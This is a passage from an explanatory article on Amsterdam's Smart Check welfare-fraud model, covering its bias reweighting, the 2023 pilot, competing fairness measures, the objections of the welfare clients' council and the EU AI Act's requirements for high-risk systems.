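Suppose a city has 1,000 past investigations, 600 of people with a Western nationality and 400 of people with a non-Western one. Of these, 45% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases were investigation-worthy, or 51% overall.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
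|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

After weighting, the share is 51% in both groups (306 of 600 and 204 of 400). Training now rewards the model less for giving high scores to characteristics that are common among non-Western applicants, because mistakes about blameless people in that group count for more. The developers need to know people's nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model doesn't use it.

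Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as those in the table. With these weights, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

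The reweighting addressed only nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to groups such as women with a migration background, or women with a migration background who live in particular postcodes.

### The pilot of 2023

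Between April and August 2023, the city used Smart Check on real applications. Fatma Çapkurt, a legal scholar at Leiden University, gives the numbers from the city's evaluation in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025). The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about one in four. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did. Staff checked each flagged application against a list of six questions before deciding whether to send it to an investigator.

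The bias returned, in the opposite direction. This table shows which group was wrongly flagged more often at each stage:

| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The accounts disagree about whether the model selected applications better than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations, and that flagged applications were hardly more likely to warrant investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and had fewer false positives. Çapkurt also cites the city's conclusion that the model selected applications more effectively.

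Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counted. For example, if caseworkers flag 100 applications and are wrong about 55, while a model flags 200 and is wrong about 100, the model's flags are right more often, but it wrongly flags 45 more people. The comparison was also weak because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The MIT Technology Review article says a person also reviewed each application. If that refers only to staff who checked the flagged applications, their decisions don't show which of the 1,582 applications caseworkers would have flagged themselves.

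In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, which reviewed Smart Check, objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty. She thinks the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce it.

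The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

### Why the bias changed direction

Chance could explain some of the change, because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, or 22% more women than men. A model that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time by chance. The pilot was therefore too small to show convincingly either that the model was biased against women or that it was fair.

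The second possibility is that the applicants had changed since the model's training. The training data came from people who were already under suspicion, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants, so some covariate shift was certain. Lighthouse Reports argues that this made the threshold of 0.56 too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people. But this difference doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, because the trial on applications from 2021 and 2022 had also used ordinary applicants, and there the model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch people. A change in applicants could have reversed the bias only if the mix had changed again by 2023.

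The correction may also have been too strong for new data. If part of the original gap was due to chance, weights that removed all of it from the old data would overcorrect. This could explain the reversal for nationality. It is less convincing for gender, where the developers had not tried to correct any bias. Reweighting can have side effects, though, as it did for parents.

Finally, a flag counted as wrong when staff decided that the application didn't need investigating. If the staff in the pilot applied a different standard from the experts in the first trial, the model's measured bias could have changed even if its scores stayed the same.

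The available results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The city could score the pilot applications with the original model and see whether it also flags more Dutch nationals. But staff did not investigate most of the applications that only the original model would have flagged, so the city wouldn't know how many of those flags were wrong. A longer pilot in which investigators also checked a random sample of unflagged applications would have been more informative, though it would have meant investigating more people they had no reason to suspect.

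### One model, four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged (statistical parity) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

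The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but worse for Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Statistical parity, which is close to what the adverse impact ratio measures in lending, doesn't account for whether the flags were right.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to measure than the false positive rate, because the city only has to find out which flags were wrong, not how many unflagged applicants were blameless.

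But an equal false positive share doesn't give blameless people in both groups an equal chance of avoiding investigation. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 26% of blameless Dutch people (13.7 / 53) and 34% of blameless non-Dutch people (13.7 / 40).

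The measures conflict whenever the groups' true rates differ and the score is imperfect. Suppose a model gives every applicant a score of either 20% or 60% and flags those with 60%. It is calibrated for both groups, so in each group, 60% of the people with the higher score and 20% of those with the lower score need investigating. In group A, 300 of 1,000 applicants need investigating, and in group B, 400 of 1,000 do.

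| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 60%) | 250, of whom 150 need investigating | 500, of whom 300 need investigating |
| Not flagged (score of 20%) | 750, of whom 150 need investigating | 500, of whom 100 need investigating |
| False positive rate | 100 of 700, or 14% | 200 of 600, or 33% |
| False negative rate | 150 of 300, or 50% | 100 of 400, or 25% |

A blameless person in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A, although each score means the same thing in both groups. If the developers gave group B the same error rates as group A, the model would correctly flag 200 of the 400 people in group B who need investigating and wrongly flag about 86 of the other 600. 70% of the flags in group B would then be right, compared with 60% in group A, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

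Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that a score can be calibrated for each group and also have both kinds of error rate equal across groups only if its predictions are perfect or the groups' true rates are the same. Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim, that when true rates differ, reducing one kind of bias is mathematically guaranteed to increase another. The theorem doesn't support that claim, because it only rules out meeting all the conditions at once. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

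The true rates in Amsterdam may also have differed less than the figures of 47% and 60% imply, because those figures depend on the judgement of the city's staff. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference is historical bias.

### What the welfare clients' council objected to

The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. After the council objected to variables such as year of birth, the developers removed age and reduced the number of inputs. But in March 2022 the council called for the whole project to stop because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

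The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. At that rate, about 47 of the pilot's 1,582 applications would have been fraudulent, so at least 361 of the 408 flagged applications would not have been. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt. Even so, a fairness measure only compares how groups share the burden, so a model that wrongly flagged 40% of every group would have a perfectly equal false positive share.

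The council also complained about a lack of transparency and democratic control. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, after years of development. Çapkurt notes that Dutch courts expect authorities to be able to explain why they selected someone for an extra check. The city had chosen a model that could provide such explanations, but it is unclear whether the people Smart Check flagged received them.

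De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply for it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that many of the objections also apply to the caseworkers who do the screening now. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

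Better procedures may not persuade the people affected to accept AI in welfare decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. It also classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud.

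The AI Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not if they profile people. Çapkurt concludes that Smart Check profiled people under the definition in EU data protection law, which the Act also uses. A similar system would therefore probably count as high-risk, even if staff made the final decisions, as they did with Smart Check.

| Subject | Main duty |
|---|---|
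| Training data | The developer must use relevant, sufficiently representative data that are as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose, and check them for bias that could lead to discrimination |
| Feedback loops | If the system continues to learn after release, the developer must remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs |
| Poisoning | The developer must take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data |
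| Monitoring after release | The developer must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, and the organisation using it must monitor it, report serious risks and suspend use if necessary |

Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system. Amsterdam did a human rights assessment of Smart Check even though the Act didn't require it to.

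Smart Check's training data would have been open to question under the duty on training data, because people already under suspicion are a poor sample of all applicants. The duty on feedback loops clearly covers a system that updates itself, but it may not cover a lender like Larkfield, which replaces its model once a year with one trained on the lender's past decisions. The Act also doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use, so a city in Amsterdam's position would still have to choose one.

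These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for welfare and credit-scoring systems. Until then, other laws limit these systems. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It did so partly because the government had not told people that SyRI was processing their data, so they could not defend themselves against it.
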